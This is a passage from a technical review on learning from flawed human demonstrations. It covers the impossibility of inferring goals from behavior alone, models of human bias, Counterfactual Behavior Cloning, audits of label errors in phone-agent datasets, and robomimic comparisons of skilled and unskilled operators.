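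Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more serious ambiguity, which arises when nobody knows how rational the person is. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns goals into behavior, including every bias and false belief. The observed policy π is then p(R). They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so more recordings cannot help. Several pairs of planner and reward could explain the worker who filed March:

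- The worker wanted to file April's expenses and had the date wrong.
- The worker wanted to file March's expenses and did so competently.
- The worker wanted to avoid filing March's expenses and reliably does the opposite of what would help.

The first theorem shows that any reward function R is compatible with the demonstrated behavior π, because there is always a planner that ignores R and outputs π. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. Whatever the learned agent does, some reward function consistent with the recordings makes its shortfall in reward at least half of the largest possible.

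Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that explains the behavior can generate π, so it can't be much simpler than π. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum, because each needs only a description of the behavior and a few extra lines of code. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. In another, the person's only goal at each moment is to perform the action observed. In the third, the person hates exactly those actions and always picks the most hated one.

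Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. If a planner p produces the policy π from the reward R, then a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p produces the same policy from −R, and the program for this second explanation is only two minus signs longer.

These results hold for programming languages that can express such basic operations briefly, which is a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is much more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a full account of someone's biases must include a great deal of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and change their minds when someone argues with them. But the sign reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture,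 and it is enough to show that we can't determine what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior.

The argument matters when a developer wants the agent to depart from the recordings and do what the person meant. It does not affect plain behavior cloning, which only copies the person's actions, because all of these explanations predict the same actions.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result for a person who learns from experience. The person repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, but misperceives some outcomes. If an option succeeds with probability μ, and the person perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, the option appears to succeed with probability

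ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Someone who notices every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes will treat an option that works 20% of the time exactly as an unbiased person treats one that works 60% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices cannot tell the two people apart, no matter how long the record is.

The theorem requires that the observer doesn't see the outcomes. A screen recording often shows whether a submission went through, so it can contain evidence the theorem excludes. Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can make an option fail repeatedly to detect confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. An unbiased person gives the option up, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. The test can miss a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. For example, a person who overlooks some successes but perceives every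 failure correctly reacts to the forced failures as an unbiased person would.

### Evidence and assumptions from outside the recordings

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Practical methods for inferring goals from behavior need to include some of them.

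Known patterns in human error can help reveal what a person intended. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Under a model of noisy rationality, the student could have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Knowing that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take settles the question in favor of the first explanation. But assuming the wrong bias can lead to harmful mistakes. An agent that attributed the student's late nights of writing to a preference for immediate pleasure might decide that the student enjoys them, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again. More recent work tries to measure biases instead of choosing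 one in advance. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), for instance, uses a model of planning that takes people's attention into account.

Recordings of software use normally include an instruction, which is further evidence of the person's goal. If the goal is known, behavior reveals more about the person's beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a player who is serving in a game and receives a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. If the expense worker was definitely trying to follow the instruction, choosing March reveals a false belief about the date. The instruction is weaker evidence when the worker may have been pursuing something else, or when someone rewrote the task description afterwards to match the recording.

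A robot can also ask for evidence that its demonstrations lack. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people give ordinary demonstrations, then give more while paying attention to particular features of the task. The method assumes that the same reward function underlies both sets, but gives each feature a separate rationality value in each set. If an operator didn't think about how close the arm passed to a laptop, the first demonstrations would count as weak evidence about laptops rather than as evidence that the operator didn't care.

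A developer can also learn the bias from tasks whose goal is known, then use it to infer the goals of other tasks. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people moving through 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged risks, and each type also had a noisy version. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. An agent acting on the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum on average, compared with 79.7% under an assumption of noisy rationality and 67.0% under an assumption of perfect planning.

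The neural network was itself an imperfect planner. For perfect demonstrators, it reached 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for an exact planning formula. For noisy demonstrators, the network reached 91.4%, while the formula fell to 8.7%. An exact model is therefore better when its assumptions hold, but it can fail almost completely when they do not.

Shah and colleagues also tried to learn planner and reward together without any known rewards. The agent earned 86.4% of the maximum when the network started out as a nearly perfect planner, but only 2.6% without that starting assumption. Yet the version without the assumption was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do on new grids. For perfect demonstrators, it was right 72% of the time, against 62% for the version trained with known rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity, in which a model can predict behavior well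 and still be wrong about the goal.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) drop the model of the planner and train a network to map behavior directly to rewards, using examples with known rewards. Their method performs close to the maximum on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues, and on simulated robot tasks it infers rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allow. They prove that with enough data the method makes the best possible use of the behavior, if people behave the same way in training and in later use. The known rewards supply the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. However, the method requires recordings of people whose goals are reliably known and who make the same kinds of mistakes as the later demonstrators.

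Newcomers are unlikely to meet that condition for long, because their errors change as they learn the tool. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier methods for modeling human error assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed, and studies how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Every model of human error will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much the inferred reward changes as a result. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. The discouraging result is that when actions are continuous, a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's real behavior in every situation and still lead to a hugely wrong reward. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at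 the exact actions in the dataset. The researchers acknowledge that such a demonstrator is implausible, since the person might have to strongly favor a joystick push of 0.5137 but not one of 0.5136.

For better-behaved people, they prove that

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL]

Here θ\* contains the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. KL measures how far the person's choices differ from the model's in the situations the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood of an action falls as the reward parameters move away from their best-fitting values. Halving the modeling error halves the bound on the reward error. The main condition is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

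The guarantee can also be very loose for long tasks. If the person has false beliefs about what actions do, the bound on KL grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, that factor is 10,000.

In simulations the error grew much more gently. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted and overconfident demonstrators on grids, and moon-lander pilots who misjudged the engine or were still learning. They then recorded ten people playing the lander game, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play toward a clone of the players' behavior. The unknown reward in that test was a single number, and the theory assumes that the data can identify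 the reward. The results therefore show that modest modeling errors can be harmless when the data leave no ambiguity about the reward.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which errors the common models tolerate. Schwarzer and colleagues summarize an earlier finding by Skalse and Abate that assuming noisy rationality leads to the right policies in the long run only if people take the best action most often. The same condition determines whether a majority vote over demonstrators succeeds, so inferring goals with the standard model does not correct a mistake that most people make.

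Flawed behavior can even reveal more about intent than perfect behavior, if the observer has a correct model of the flaw. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible settings for what the driver wanted. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under every setting. Those who planned three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. Identifying the setting required 1.386 units of information. An observer who knew how far ahead the drivers planned gained 0.696 units, about half of that, from the three-step drivers, but only 0.004 from the seven-step drivers.

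In small random decision problems, all but one of the biases tested had some strength at which biased behavior revealed more about what the demonstrator wanted than perfectly rational behavior did. But when the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess. An observer that assumed the right type of bias often did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, even if it had the strength wrong. The demonstrators were all simulated, partly because nobody has a reliable record of real people's preferences to check the inferences against.

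### Counterfactual Behavior Cloning

Sagheb and Losey developed a method, Counterfactual Behavior Cloning, that looks for the intended behavior without estimating a reward. It treats each recorded action as a hint and assumes that the intended action lies somewhere nearby. For a recorded action a, the candidates are all actions a′ within a radius Δ that the designer chooses:

C(s, a) = {a′ : ‖a − a′‖ ≤ Δ}

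The loss adds up two terms over all recorded steps:

L(θ) = Σ [ H(π̂_θ) + KL(π̂_θ, π_θ) ]

π_θ is the policy being trained, and π̂_θ is the same policy restricted to the candidates and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. H is entropy, which is low when the policy concentrates on one action. The KL term works out as minus the logarithm of the total probability that π_θ gives to the candidates, so it is zero when the policy never leaves the radius. Together, the terms reward a policy for choosing decisively while staying near the recordings. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs in similar situations, so a policy with this freedom usually settles on a smoother pattern than the recorded one.

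Suppose three operators in almost the same situation move a gripper 8, 10 and 13 mm, and the radius Δ is 3 mm. Any output from 10 to 11 mm is within Δ of all three. But if the joystick makes every newcomer who intends to move 10 mm move 13 mm instead, any output from 10 to 16 mm fits equally well, so the loss does not favor 10 mm.

At Δ = 0 the method is ordinary behavior cloning. If Δ is large enough to include every action, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation minimizes the loss, whatever people demonstrated. Simplicity alone is again not enough to infer intent, so the method also needs the radius Δ, which sets how far a demonstrated action may be from the intended one. Sagheb and Losey suggest values from 0.2 for skilled demonstrators to 0.5 for poor ones, after rescaling actions so that the largest has length 1.

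In their user study, 20 people used a joystick to make a robot arm hit an air hockey puck. Each practiced for two to five minutes and then recorded two minutes of play, or about 2,400 pairs of situation and action. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained policies on samples of 200 to 3,200 pairs, using five sample sizes and ten training runs for each. Averaged over all sizes, the new method hit the puck more often than behavior cloning and two other methods designed for imperfect data (p < 0.001 for each comparison). It also needed less time per hit. The arm traveled less per hit than with behavior cloning, but no less than with a method that weights demonstrations by estimated skill. Robots trained with that method stayed near their starting position and often missed.

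The largest sample held only 160 seconds of play, from a pool of about 40 minutes. Random errors matter most when data are scarce, so the advantage over behavior cloning could shrink with more recordings. On a standard dataset of six operators of varying skill using a robot arm to put a can in a bin, the new method improved on behavior cloning by 21%. With simulated demonstrators who usually acted perfectly and occasionally at random, a method that favors the most common action sometimes did better. The new method also took about five times as long to train as behavior cloning.

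A preference for simple behavior can remove deliberate actions. Suppose an operator carrying a cup at full speed veers 20 degrees to keep it away from a laptop. After the actions are rescaled, veering and going straight differ by about 0.35, which is within the radius of 0.4 that Sagheb and Losey used in most experiments. A policy that goes straight over the laptop therefore incurs no penalty, just as if an unsteady hand had caused the detour. If most other recordings in similar positions go straight, that policy is also the simpler explanation.

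Sagheb and Losey report that when they made Δ too large, the policies lost details of the task and performance fell, sometimes below that of behavior cloning. They also expect the method to handle distinct strategies badly. If some people pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the policy will probably learn only one side. If demonstrators have different goals, the policy will probably learn only one of the tasks, so Sagheb and Losey recommend sorting the recordings by intent before training. For the expense claims, someone would first have to find out which workers meant to file March's claims.

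## Audits: how many errors recorded interactions contain

Several research groups have checked published datasets of phone use for errors, some with human reviewers and some with AI models. Their error rates range from about 5% to nearly 60%, and much of that spread comes from differences in method. Some groups judged whole trajectories and others single steps. Some sampled recordings at random, while others examined only cases where agents had already failed.

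### Android in the Wild

Android in the Wild is the largest dataset of people operating phones, with about 715,000 trajectories that average 6.5 steps. In *DigiData*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) had reviewers check a random sample of 20,000 of these trajectories. The reviewers, who had been trained to check the paper's own dataset, judged that 84% reached the stated goal. For their own dataset, Sun and colleagues count a trajectory as successful only if two reviewers agree that it is. If they applied the same rule here, the other 16% includes trajectories on which the reviewers disagreed.

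Chai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AMEX*, checked single steps instead. They had trained an agent on Android in the Wild and on their own phone dataset, AMEX, and its actions matched the recorded ones 78.72% of the time on the Android in the Wild test set. To learn whether the mismatches were errors by the agent or in the recordings, they hired people to judge a 5% sample of that test set. Part of the sample came from episodes where the agent matched the recordings only about 66% of the time, and the rest came from the other episodes. The judges first removed repeated and useless screenshots. For each remaining screen, they decided whether the agent's action was correct and whether the recorded one was, and they could accept both.

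| Episodes sampled | Agent's actions accepted | Recorded actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Poor match with the recordings | 86.43% | 81.25% |
| All other episodes | 93.95% | 93.43% |

Chai and colleagues cite the gaps between 78.72%, 86.43% and 93.95% as evidence that the test labels are unreliable, but all three numbers are scores of the agent. The first measures its agreement with the recordings, and the other two measure approval by human judges. The error rates of the recordings are in the last column: 18.75% for the poorly matched episodes and 6.57% for the others. The paper calls the second group "Random", but that group excludes the poorly matched episodes, so 6.57% probably understates the rate for the whole test set. The overall rate lies between the two figures, but it can't be calculated without the relative sizes of the two groups.

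Both figures also exclude redundant screenshots, a common fault, because the judges had already discarded them. Wrong labels explain less of the agent's poor scores than Chai and colleagues suggest. In the poorly matched episodes, the agent disagreed with the recording on about 34% of steps, while the recording was wrong on about 19%. The remaining disagreements must come from redundant screens, the agent's own mistakes, and cases where both actions were fine.

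If steps were wrong independently of each other at the step-level rate of 6.57%, and any wrong step ruined the task, about 64% of 6.5-step recordings would succeed. Sun and colleagues' reviewers found an 84% success rate. Either people often recovered from their wrong steps, or the wrong steps cluster in a minority of recordings.

A third check rejected a much larger share of the data. In *SpiritSight Agent*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to clean 1.48 million steps from the same dataset. For each step except the last, they gave the model the task, the recorded action and the screenshots from before and after the action. The model described what had changed and then judged whether the action was reasonable. Huang and colleagues kept 0.63 million steps and discarded the other 57%.

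Two experienced annotators then reviewed 100 kept steps and 100 discarded ones. They agreed with 93.7% of the decisions to keep a step but only 76.3% of the decisions to discard one. At that rate, the cleaning discarded about 200,000 sound steps. The annotators could see the model's decision when they made their own, which may have biased them toward agreeing with it.

Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that about 46% of the steps in the dataset were faulty, far more than Chai and colleagues' judges found. Part of the gap may come from the final steps because, according to the paper, the researchers removed those that the model considered successful. That may be a writing error, but if they did so, they removed correct steps along with the faulty ones. The 57% reflects how strict the cleaning was, and is a poor estimate of how often people or recorders made errors.

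### AndroidControl

AndroidControl is smaller, with about 15,000 recordings, but it covers 833 apps and has a written instruction for each step as well as for the whole task, so each recorded action can be checked against its own instruction. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 20% of the dataset's action types or coordinates are wrong. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, compared the recorded action with the step instruction in a sample of 500 steps and rejected 102 of them (20.4%). The paper describes no human check of the rejections.

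With 500 steps, chance alone would move the result by about 3.5 percentage points either way. Errors by the judge could move it much further. If e is the true share of faulty items, s the share of faulty items that a judge rejects and f the share of sound items that it wrongly rejects, the judge will report an error rate of

r = s·e + f·(1 − e)

Sun and colleagues tested several model judges on 556 agent trajectories that people had already labeled as successes or failures. GPT-4o was the most accurate, rejecting 90% of the failures but also 14% of the successes. A judge with those rates would reject about 18% of the recordings in a dataset where only 5% fail. Judging a single step against a plain instruction is probably easier than judging a whole trajectory, so Qwen3-VL-32B may have done better. But when faults are rare, even a low rate of rejecting good steps inflates the estimated error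 rate.

The comparison also misses some errors. If the expense worker chose March and the step instruction read "choose March", the two would match even if the task had asked for a different month.

Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, sorted the faults by type. They ran three AI models on the benchmark and set aside the samples that all three failed, on the theory that a sample nobody can solve is likely to be flawed. A language model then named a cause for each failure and proposed a correction, and human experts reviewed a random sample of its proposals. Leung and colleagues give an example of each of their three categories:

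- **Unclear task.** The instruction is to get inspiration from literature artwork by a named artist, with no hint of where in the app to look.
- **Several valid actions.** The task is to look for a venison goulash recipe. The recorded action types the text, but tapping the search bar first would be just as good.
- **Wrong label.** Search results for literature art are already on the screen, and the recorded action is a swipe to the left that does nothing toward finding any.

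The paper reports wrong labels in 37.63% "of samples" but does not define which samples. It also says that the three categories together affect over 70% of AndroidControl, and elsewhere that about 30% of the benchmark is flawed. Both statements cannot be true of the whole benchmark. The 37.63% and 70% figures are most likely shares of the samples that all three models failed. The paper's overview diagram fits this reading, because it marks one group as about 30% of the benchmark and another as about 20%, and 70% of 30% is 21%.

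| Category | Published share | Share of all samples, if the failed ones are 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 24.13% | 7.2% |
| Several valid actions | 8.12% | 2.4% |
| Wrong label | 37.63% | 11.3% |

On this reading, about one sample in nine has a wrong label. The total of 21% does not confirm Yang and colleagues' 20%, because they looked only for wrong actions and coordinates, while nearly half of the 21% consists of vague instructions and acceptable alternatives. Nobody reviewed the samples that at least one model got right, so the audit could have missed errors where a model made the same mistake as the person.

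### When the recording no longer shows the goal

Some recordings contain no wrong steps, yet a reviewer could not see how they match their instruction. In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) train models to watch a recording and describe what the person wanted. They give the example of someone told to delete all emails from a certain sender when the mailbox contains none. The person looks for the messages, finds nothing and stops. Nothing in the recording shows that they meant to delete anything, and a viewer would probably guess that they wanted to check whether the sender had written.

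Whether this counts as an error depends on what the recording is for and how strict the reviewer is. An agent that receives the instruction and sees the empty list should learn to stop, but the pair of recording and instruction is misleading for a system that infers goals from behavior. Sun and colleagues instruct their model judge to count a task as achieved if the agent took the necessary steps and something outside its control blocked it. The email recording would pass under that rule, but a stricter reviewer who looked for deleted emails would fail it.

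Cohen and colleagues found a related problem when training a system that summarizes each step and then infers the goal from the summaries. When the goal descriptions used in training contained details missing from the summaries, the model learned to make up details. They fixed this by deleting the unsupported details from the descriptions before training. The summaries had left out information that the recordings contained, but a model trained on recordings that don't show the goal would presumably also learn to make up details.

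Impossible instructions are one source of these mismatches. For AMEX, people wrote five to ten tasks for each app, and GPT generated 80 to 100 more in the same style. Some of the generated tasks involved electronics in a cosmetics shop's app, or hotel stays on dates that had already passed. Chai and colleagues had people remove or rewrite such tasks before anyone recorded them.

Another safeguard is to check that the steps in each finished recording match the stated task. According to Cohen and colleagues, annotators did this for Mind2Web, a set of 2,350 demonstrations on websites. AndroidControl had no such check, and Cohen and colleagues describe its labels as noisier for that reason. None of the audits here measured how many mismatches remain in Mind2Web, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

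A check of this kind would catch the expense worker's mistake if the instruction said "April". If it said "last month", the reviewer would also need to know the date of the request. Even then, a reviewer can only confirm that the behavior is compatible with the stated goal. For example, someone who chooses a flight for its price may make the same clicks as someone who chooses it for its departure time. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's descriptions of the goals behind recordings matched each other for only 80% of web recordings and 76% of phone recordings.

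### How DigiData's makers checked their recordings

Sun and colleagues at Meta collected DigiData, a set of 152,000 trajectories in 26 Android apps. The tasks average 9.2 steps, and many involve features that ordinary users seldom open. The people who recorded the tasks reviewed each recording before uploading it, and could mark a task as impossible and explain why. Before any further checks, 94.6% of the trajectories achieved their goal.

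The next stage was a separate review by more than 100 contractors, whom the team trained in two groups. The contractors practiced on recordings from Android in the Wild, then took a qualifying test on DigiData trajectories that the team had already judged. A grading sheet set the number of points deducted for each reviewing mistake. In regular work, reviewers lost 11 points for a wrong verdict on whether the trajectory achieved its goal, for a wrong cause of failure, or for misjudging whether the task made sense. They lost 5 points for a wrong verdict on a single step and 2 for a confusing misspelling. During training, the deductions for these mistakes were 16, 8 and 4 points. Sun and colleagues do not report how many points reviewers typically lost, which would have shown how reliable the verdicts were.

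The paper gives two accounts of how the reviewers' verdicts were combined with a model's. According to the appendix, two people reviewed every trajectory, and it passed only if both accepted it. According to the main text, a model judged each trajectory first, people reviewed only those it rejected, and a trajectory passed if either the model or a person accepted it.

The difference in acceptance rules affects the comparison with Android in the Wild. Suppose each check wrongly rejects 5% of good recordings, independently of other checks. A rule that requires two checks to both accept a recording would reject almost 10% of the good ones, while a rule that requires only one of the two to accept would reject 0.25%. If Android in the Wild faced the first rule and DigiData the second, the rules explain part of the gap between 84% and 94.6%. They probably don't explain all of it, but the gap can't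 be treated as a difference in quality alone.

Sun and colleagues also report that 100% of DigiData's trajectories achieve their goal after the review, in the sense that every remaining trajectory passed it. In their test of model judges, a version of Llama 4 trained to judge trajectories rejected 92% of the failed ones and accepted the other 8%. If it did as well on human recordings, and people never checked what it accepted, a failure rate of 5.4% before review would fall to about 0.4%, which is still very low compared with the other datasets.

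### Newcomers' detours and slips of the finger

None of these audits separates unfamiliarity errors, which newcomers tend to share, from execution noise, which varies randomly. Leung and colleagues' category of wrong labels could contain both. For example, the person who swiped left past the search results may have been exploring an unfamiliar app or brushed the screen by accident, or the recorder may have logged a gesture that never happened.

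DigiData's reviewers came closest to collecting the information needed to tell types of error apart. They recorded whether each step was correct, whether it was critical to the goal and whether another step was missing before it, and they chose a cause for each failed trajectory. A wrong but unimportant step would often be a detour, a wrong critical step could be a structural error, and a missing step suggests a fault in the recorder. Sun and colleagues published no breakdown of these answers, so readers can use the reviews only for the overall success rate.

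The instructions given to the people being recorded also affect how many detours the recordings contain. DigiData's guidelines told them to complete the task "as directly as possible". Chai and colleagues had noticed that agents trained on earlier datasets had trouble returning to a previous page, so they asked people to act naturally and let them take wrong steps, which led to more presses of the back button. Wang and colleagues made a similar choice for AgentNet, their dataset of desktop recordings. An auditor who marked every wrong turn as a fault would rate such datasets worse for containing recoveries that their makers wanted.

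### From an error rate to its effects

The error rate of a dataset does not show how much worse the trained agent will be. Chai and colleagues trained their agent largely on Android in the Wild, whose training recordings presumably have much the same faults as the test recordings. Yet in the poorly matched episodes, the judges accepted 86.43% of the agent's actions, compared with 81.25% of the recorded actions. This would be expected if many of the mistakes in the data were scattered. In the other episodes, the agent's acceptance rate was only half a percentage point higher, which could easily be chance. The agent was also trained on AMEX, and that better data may explain some of its advantage.

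A count of wrong steps gives every step the same weight. A 20% error rate may do little harm if the errors are spread over many different buttons, while a much lower rate can include one screen where most people go wrong. These audits don't report how often different people made the same mistake on the same screen, so readers can't tell which case applies. Leung and colleagues say that training on larger sets of AndroidControl data sometimes lowered their models' accuracy, which they attribute to bad labels. They report no experiment that changes only the labels, so other differences between the training sets could also be responsible.

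Errors in a test set distort the scores researchers use to judge agents and training data. If 10% of the recorded actions in a test are wrong, an agent that always acts correctly can score at most about 90%. The same people usually record both the training and test data, so an agent that has learned their shared mistakes can get credit for repeating them.

Differences in habit that aren't errors can also lower an agent's test score. The people who recorded Android in the Wild tended to search for an app by name, while those who recorded AMEX tended to look for it in the app library. Chai and colleagues' agent scored 69.3% on AMEX when they trained it on AMEX data that excluded the test apps, and 45.6% when they trained it on Android in the Wild. They attribute the drop partly to these habits and partly to older versions of the apps.

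Leung and colleagues measured how much such problems had lowered scores on the harder, task-level version of AndroidControl. They first changed the scoring rule so that a click anywhere on the correct button counted, not only one at or very near the recorded point. This raised the scores of five models by 6.9 to 11.5 percentage points. Correcting the flawed samples then added another 3.1 to 6.2 points, a smaller gain for every model. The score of the largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, rose from 61.2% to 71.7% and then to 76.5%.

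The second gain is probably inflated. Leung and colleagues corrected only samples that their three selection models had failed, so the corrections could raise those models' scores but not lower them. The corrections also moved their own model, Magma-R1, ahead of InfiGUI-R1. Magma-R1 scored 57.6% to InfiGUI-R1's 59.0% on the original test, and 75.3% to 70.7% on the corrected one. They had drawn Magma-R1's 2,400 training samples from the corrected data, which may have helped it.

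Yang and colleagues worked out how valid alternatives weaken the link between such a score and real success. Let H be the number of steps in a task, M the chance that the agent takes the recorded action, and η the chance that it takes a different action that is also valid. Then its chance J of completing the task satisfies

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

C measures how much more often the agent meets some situation than that situation appears in the recordings, and equals 1 when the two frequencies match. For a five-step task with C = 1, M = 0.85 and η = 0.13, the agent completes at least 90% of tasks. A researcher who knows only that M = 0.85 must assume that the remaining 15% of actions were wrong, and can guarantee only that the agent completes at least 25% of tasks.

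The derivation assumes that the recorded action is always valid, and therefore that any action matching it is valid too. But Yang and colleagues themselves estimate that 20% of the labels in the original AndroidControl are wrong, which is one reason they tested on the 398 steps that their model judge had passed.

Judging agents on whole tasks avoids comparing their steps with recorded ones. Sun and colleagues had people watch several agents and ranked the agents by how many tasks they completed. The ranking by matched steps had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking from human observation, where 1 is perfect agreement, while rankings by model judges reached 0.83 to 0.94. Two of the team's own agents, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, both matched 70.7% of recorded steps, but the smaller one completed 44.3% of the tasks and the larger one 42.1%. Human experts completed 90.1% of the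 same tasks.

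## Controlled comparisons of skilled and unskilled operators

One direct way to measure how much flawed recordings harm a trained agent's performance is to have people of different skill record the same task, train the same algorithm on each group's recordings and compare how often the policies succeed. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran the study of this kind that later work builds on, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. It is usually called robomimic, after the software and data they released with it.

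Six operators used smartphones to steer simulated robot arms while they watched video in a web browser. Two were experienced (the "better" group), two were adequate ("okay") and two were inexperienced ("worse"). Each recorded 50 demonstrations of each of three tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a drink can into a smaller bin (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square). For a fourth task, Transport, the operators worked in pairs, each controlling one of two arms that passed a hammer between containers. Separately, experienced operators recorded these four tasks and a fifth, Tool Hang, in which they assembled a frame and hung a wrench on it.

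On Square, the better operators took 185 steps on average (about 9 seconds) and the worse ones 357 (about 18 seconds). Mandlekar and colleagues name missed grasps and unsteady movement as other signs of low skill. But every Square recording ends with the nut in place, according to *Learning to Discern* (Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which later used the operator groups to test a filter. The comparison therefore covers unfamiliarity errors and execution noise in successful demonstrations. It can't show the effect of intent mismatch, since everyone knew the goal and reached it.

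Plain behavior cloning chose each action from the current observation alone. A second version, BC-RNN, used a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, and cleared this memory every ten steps, or half a second. Both versions could represent up to five distinct options for the next action. Except where noted below, the policies received the exact positions of objects instead of camera images.

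A policy's success rate can swing widely during training, so the reported result depends on which saved version, or checkpoint, is chosen. Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy 40 times during training, with 50 rollouts each time, and reported the highest success rate, averaged over three training runs. This favors lucky checkpoints. If all 40 had a true success rate of 70%, the best would score about 83% on average. Choosing checkpoints this way also requires a simulator. In one test on Square, the best checkpoint succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out recordings, the usual choice in supervised learning, succeeded 2.7% of the time. The researchers used the same procedure for every group's recordings, so the differences between groups are more trustworthy than the success rates themselves.

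| Recordings used for training | Can, plain cloning | Can, BC-RNN | Square, plain cloning | Square, BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 worse | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 okay | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 better | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 better and 100 okay | 90.7% | 100% | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| 100 better and 100 worse | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

With plain cloning, using the better operators' recordings instead of the worse operators' raised the success rate by 27 percentage points on Can and 37 on Square. On Lift, the easiest task, policies trained on each of the three groups' recordings succeeded at least 96% of the time. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of operator on Can, where BC-RNN did better with the worse operators' recordings than plain cloning did with the better operators', but not on Square, which needs more precision.

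### Adding worse recordings to good ones

On the Square task, adding 100 poor recordings to 100 good ones lowered the success rate of plain behavioral cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of BC-RNN from 66.0% to 73.3%.

The amount of data doubled at the same time, so the rise doesn't show that the errors were harmless to BC-RNN. A fair test would compare the mixture with 200 recordings from the better operators, who made only 100. The closest substitute is the set of 200 Square recordings by one experienced operator, on which plain cloning reached 78.7% and BC-RNN 84.0%. By that measure, another 100 good recordings would have helped BC-RNN considerably more than the 100 poor ones did. The substitute probably exaggerates the difference, because one person's recordings are also more uniform than those of four people. For plain cloning, the doubling strengthens the conclusion that the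 added recordings did harm, because more data normally helps.

BC-RNN's gain is also uncertain. Its success rate on the mixture had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across three training runs, nearly as large as the gain. The gain disappeared when Mandlekar and colleagues trained on camera images. Adding the worse recordings then changed BC-RNN's success rate on Square from 60.0% to 57.3%, while plain cloning again lost about 11 points.

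Each skill group contained only two people, so personal habits could account for part of any difference between groups. The Transport results suggest that such habits matter. BC-RNN succeeded 18.7% of the time when trained on 50 recordings by two better operators, 7.3% with a better and an okay operator, and 22.7% with a better and a worse operator, even though that last pair took the longest to do the task. With images, two better operators gave the best result, but the better-and-worse pair still gave much better results than the better-and-okay pair.

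### Why memory might help

BC-RNN's advantage over plain behavioral cloning was largest with data from the least skilled operators. On the Square task, the advantage was 17 points with the worse operators' recordings and 7 with the better operators'. One possible reason is that unskilled operators may hesitate and retry more often, which Zeng and colleagues found less harmful when a policy had access to a longer history.

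But memory also helped with expert recordings. On Transport, BC-RNN beat plain cloning by 54 points with expert recordings and by the same margin with the mixed group's. Even skilled people respond to what they saw a moment ago, because they need time to react. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, measured this on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The observation from ten steps earlier predicted people's actions best, which could not happen if they acted only on the current view.

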